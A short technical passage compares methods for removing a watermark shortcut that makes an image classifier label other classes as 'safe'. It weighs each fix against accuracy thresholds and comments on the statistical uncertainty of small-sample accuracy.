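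| Correction | Clean images of other classes that become "safe" when watermarked (%) | Accuracy on safes without a watermark (%) | Worst drop in another class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 70 | 0 |
| Pruning | 1 | 69 | 22 |
| Class-conditional projection | 3 | 68 | 0 |
| Editing the weights for "safe" | 1 | 58 | 0 |

If the limits were 3 per cent for the first column and a loss of 5 points for each of the other two, only the class-conditional projection would pass. Pruning does best in the first two columns but fails because of one class, perhaps "puma". The weight edit protects every other class but makes the classifier miss too many safes.

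Accuracy measured on few images is also uncertain. For the birds with a detected box, accuracy was 32 out of 33, and its 95 per cent interval reaches down to about 84 per cent.
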